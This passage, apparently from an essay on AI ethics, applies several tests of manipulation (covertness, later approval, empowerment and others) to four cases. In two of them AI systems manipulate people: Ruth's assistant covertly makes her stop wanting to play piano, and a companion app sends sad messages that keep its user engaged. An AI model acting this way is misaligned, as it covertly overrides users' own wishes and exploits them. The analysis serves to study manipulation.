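Most people would probably accept the tutor and the therapist and reject the other two. The bounded influence test reverses all four judgments, because the good changes happen quickly and the bad ones slowly. The covertness test misjudges the tutor, which hides a harmless purpose, and the app, which is open about a harmful one. All four systems pass the tests of later approval and epistemic integrity, so neither test could protect Ruth or the app's user.

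Only empowerment and Ammann's test match the expected verdict in every case, and both require a lot of judgment. For example, the table lists Ruth as unable to redirect the change because she didn't notice it, but she was free to stop using her assistant, so someone could reasonably say that she was able to redirect it and didn't. Counting points on a scale would be much easier to automate than settling that disagreement.

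Small changes to the cases would alter the verdicts. If the man's family had sent him to the therapist and he wanted to keep gambling, the therapist would not have his permission, although treatment might still benefit him. The therapist's role would not determine whether the treatment was acceptable, since therapists are expected both to respect their clients' wishes and to care about their health. If Ruth had asked for help in wanting less, she would have permitted the same soothing remarks.

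The tutor could remove the main objections to its method by asking the student whether she would like to become interested in mathematics for its own sake, and she might well agree. Ruth's assistant would have had to ask whether it could make her stop wanting to play the piano, and she would probably have refused. Asking first would therefore distinguish the two systems, even though both influenced people without telling them.

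The companion app's user already knows what the app is designed to do, so telling her would not help show whether it manipulates her. The developers could instead remove the sad messages for a month and see whether she spends more time with her friends. If she does, the messages were probably keeping her on the app. If she doesn't, she may prefer the app's company, or a month may be too short to undo the habit.
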